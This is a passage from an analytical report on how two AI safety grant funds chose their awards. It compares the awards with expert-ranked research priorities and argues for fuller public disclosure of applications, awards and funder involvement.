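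Some of the codes are debatable too. Morgan State's project may be about whether AI tools help defenders, in which case a bad result would embarrass the sellers of those tools more than the people responsible for safety. FutureHouse's title doesn't mention a danger. If both moved to "nobody", the AI Safety Fund's count would fall to five of eleven. A second coder might move Van Roy's project the other way, since a proof that ordinary training produces misaligned models would worry every developer, and the funds would then be almost level.

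The second coding treats all bad news as equal, although some findings are worse for developers than others. Five of the seven awkward awards in the companies' fund concern biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers already publish their own tests on these subjects, and a finding that a model is good at hacking also advertises its capability. The chatbot study would show that the safety measures don't work. The awards closest to that study are FAR.AI's and Jiang's. Jiang wants to measure failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch, a problem that arises with a filter that fails once in 2,000 attempts. Neither award's public description mentions testing one trick on every major product, and no award in either list singles out one developer.

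The AI Safety Fund's calls also covered synthetic content, such as faked images and text, but none of the eleven titles mentions it. Perhaps nobody sent a good proposal, or the fund preferred other subjects. Knowing how many applications were on synthetic content would go a long way toward showing which explanation is right, but the Forum has published only the total for all topics, which is more than 100.

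### Comparing the awards with expert priorities

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, ranked 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 rated at least one area. Each rating recorded agreement, from 1 to 5, with two statements:

- Solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
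- An extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

They multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. The table matches the five highest-ranked areas with the awards coded above.

| Research area | Score | AI Safety Fund awards | Alignment Project awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which abilities emerge as models grow | 21.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 20.22 | 2 | 0 |
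| Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 20.19 | 0 | 1 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 19.70 | 2 | 0 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 19.13 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 of 11 | 2 of 10 |

The companies' fund matches the experts' priorities much better. It published its biosecurity and cybersecurity calls before the survey opened in December 2024, so it can't have copied the ranking.

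However, the ranking rests on very few opinions. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If a fourth had given it 3, the area would have dropped from first place to a tie for fourth. Some of the experts worked in industry, so the list is not fully independent of the funders. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results as directional.

The survey also left out policy and the social effects of AI, so it can't show whether a fund neglects them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, most of them broader. The experts thought five kinds had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm even with pragmatic safeguards: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The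 AI Safety Fund's awards address the first two, but none of the 21 coded awards addresses any of the other three.

An auditor who used only the narrower list would give the companies' fund a good mark, but the broader list would reveal large gaps in both. Auditors should use both lists and check who made them. Saeri's core team declares no competing interests, but some of the experts on the panel may work for organisations with a stake in AI.

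### Other explanations for the difference

The funds' stated remits explain most of the contrast between them. The AI Safety Fund's founders set it up to pay for evaluations and red-teaming. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* limits the Alignment Project to two questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. A test of whether a chatbot helps someone make a toxin doesn't fit either. The institute makes very different grants under its systemic safety programme, which has a different remit. The programme's 20 grants cover subjects such as the privacy risks of wearable devices and ways to stop AI from working out where a photograph's subject is.

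A funder's remit can explain why a topic is missing from the research it funds, but it doesn't justify the omission, because somebody wrote the remit. A public agency wrote the Alignment Project's remit with outside advisers, and it invited proposals beyond its own list. It also suggested that applicants look at the research agendas of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for ideas. Anthropic helps to fund the project, so this was a minor form of company influence, though it was done openly.

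The mismatch with the expert ranking was partly deliberate. The organisers wrote in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that they had focused on "areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". A fund that succeeds at this will match a survey of that community poorly. A low match is therefore a reason to ask why the fund chose its areas, and here the organisers had published their reasons in advance.

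**The size of awards** probably matters less. The two funds' average grants were similar. But the Alignment Project's grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and CIFAR's four winners each get $165,000, presumably Canadian, for one year with a possible second. That amount would pay for a theorist and a student or two, but it would cover little of a study that has to recruit people and compare their performance with and without AI. The Forum did not publish the size of each award, so an auditor can't check whether its smaller grants went to the more theoretical projects.

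**Who applied** may matter more. Universities won eight of the ten coded Alignment Project awards but only four of the eleven from the AI Safety Fund, where the others went to companies and nonprofits, several of which specialise in testing models. Academics tend to propose theory, while groups that test models tend to propose evaluations. The Alignment Project accepted any kind of team from any country, but it normally pays monthly in arrears, according to the UK AI Security Institute. A university can cover salaries until the money arrives, but a five-person nonprofit may not be able to. Applications came from 42 countries and the winners from eight. Without figures on how many applications came from each country, outsiders can't tell whether this resulted from the reviewers' choices or the mix of applicants.

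### What a fund should disclose

Most of these uncertainties would disappear if the funds published a little more. An auditor needs:

- every call, with its date, the names of the people who wrote it and the advice funders gave on it
- the number of applications and awards for each hazard
- a winner, title, short summary and amount for each award, and the funders whose money paid for it
- the reasons for rejection, counted under a few fixed headings such as weak method, outside the remit, too expensive, no access to models, or a funder declined
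- any part a funder played in designing a study, running it or writing it up

AISI already does some of this for its systemic safety grants, publishing a table of project leads, organisations and titles. Adding amounts and summaries would take little work.

The last item matters because a funder's name on a paper does not show what the funder did. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, which concerns research on second-hand smoke, attributes what is known about the industry's methods to the millions of pages of internal documents that became public. It recommends that journals require authors to disclose both the funding and the sponsor's involvement in conducting the research and preparing the paper.

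Applicants may reasonably object that publishing rejected proposals would let others steal their ideas, but this objection doesn't apply to publishing totals for each hazard. If a hazard attracted only one or two applications, the fund could combine it with a related one so that nobody could identify the applicants.

If a fund will publish only one new thing, it should be the number of applications and awards for each hazard. The absence of AI Safety Fund awards for work on synthetic content means very little if the fund received two proposals, but if it received thirty, someone should explain why none was good enough.
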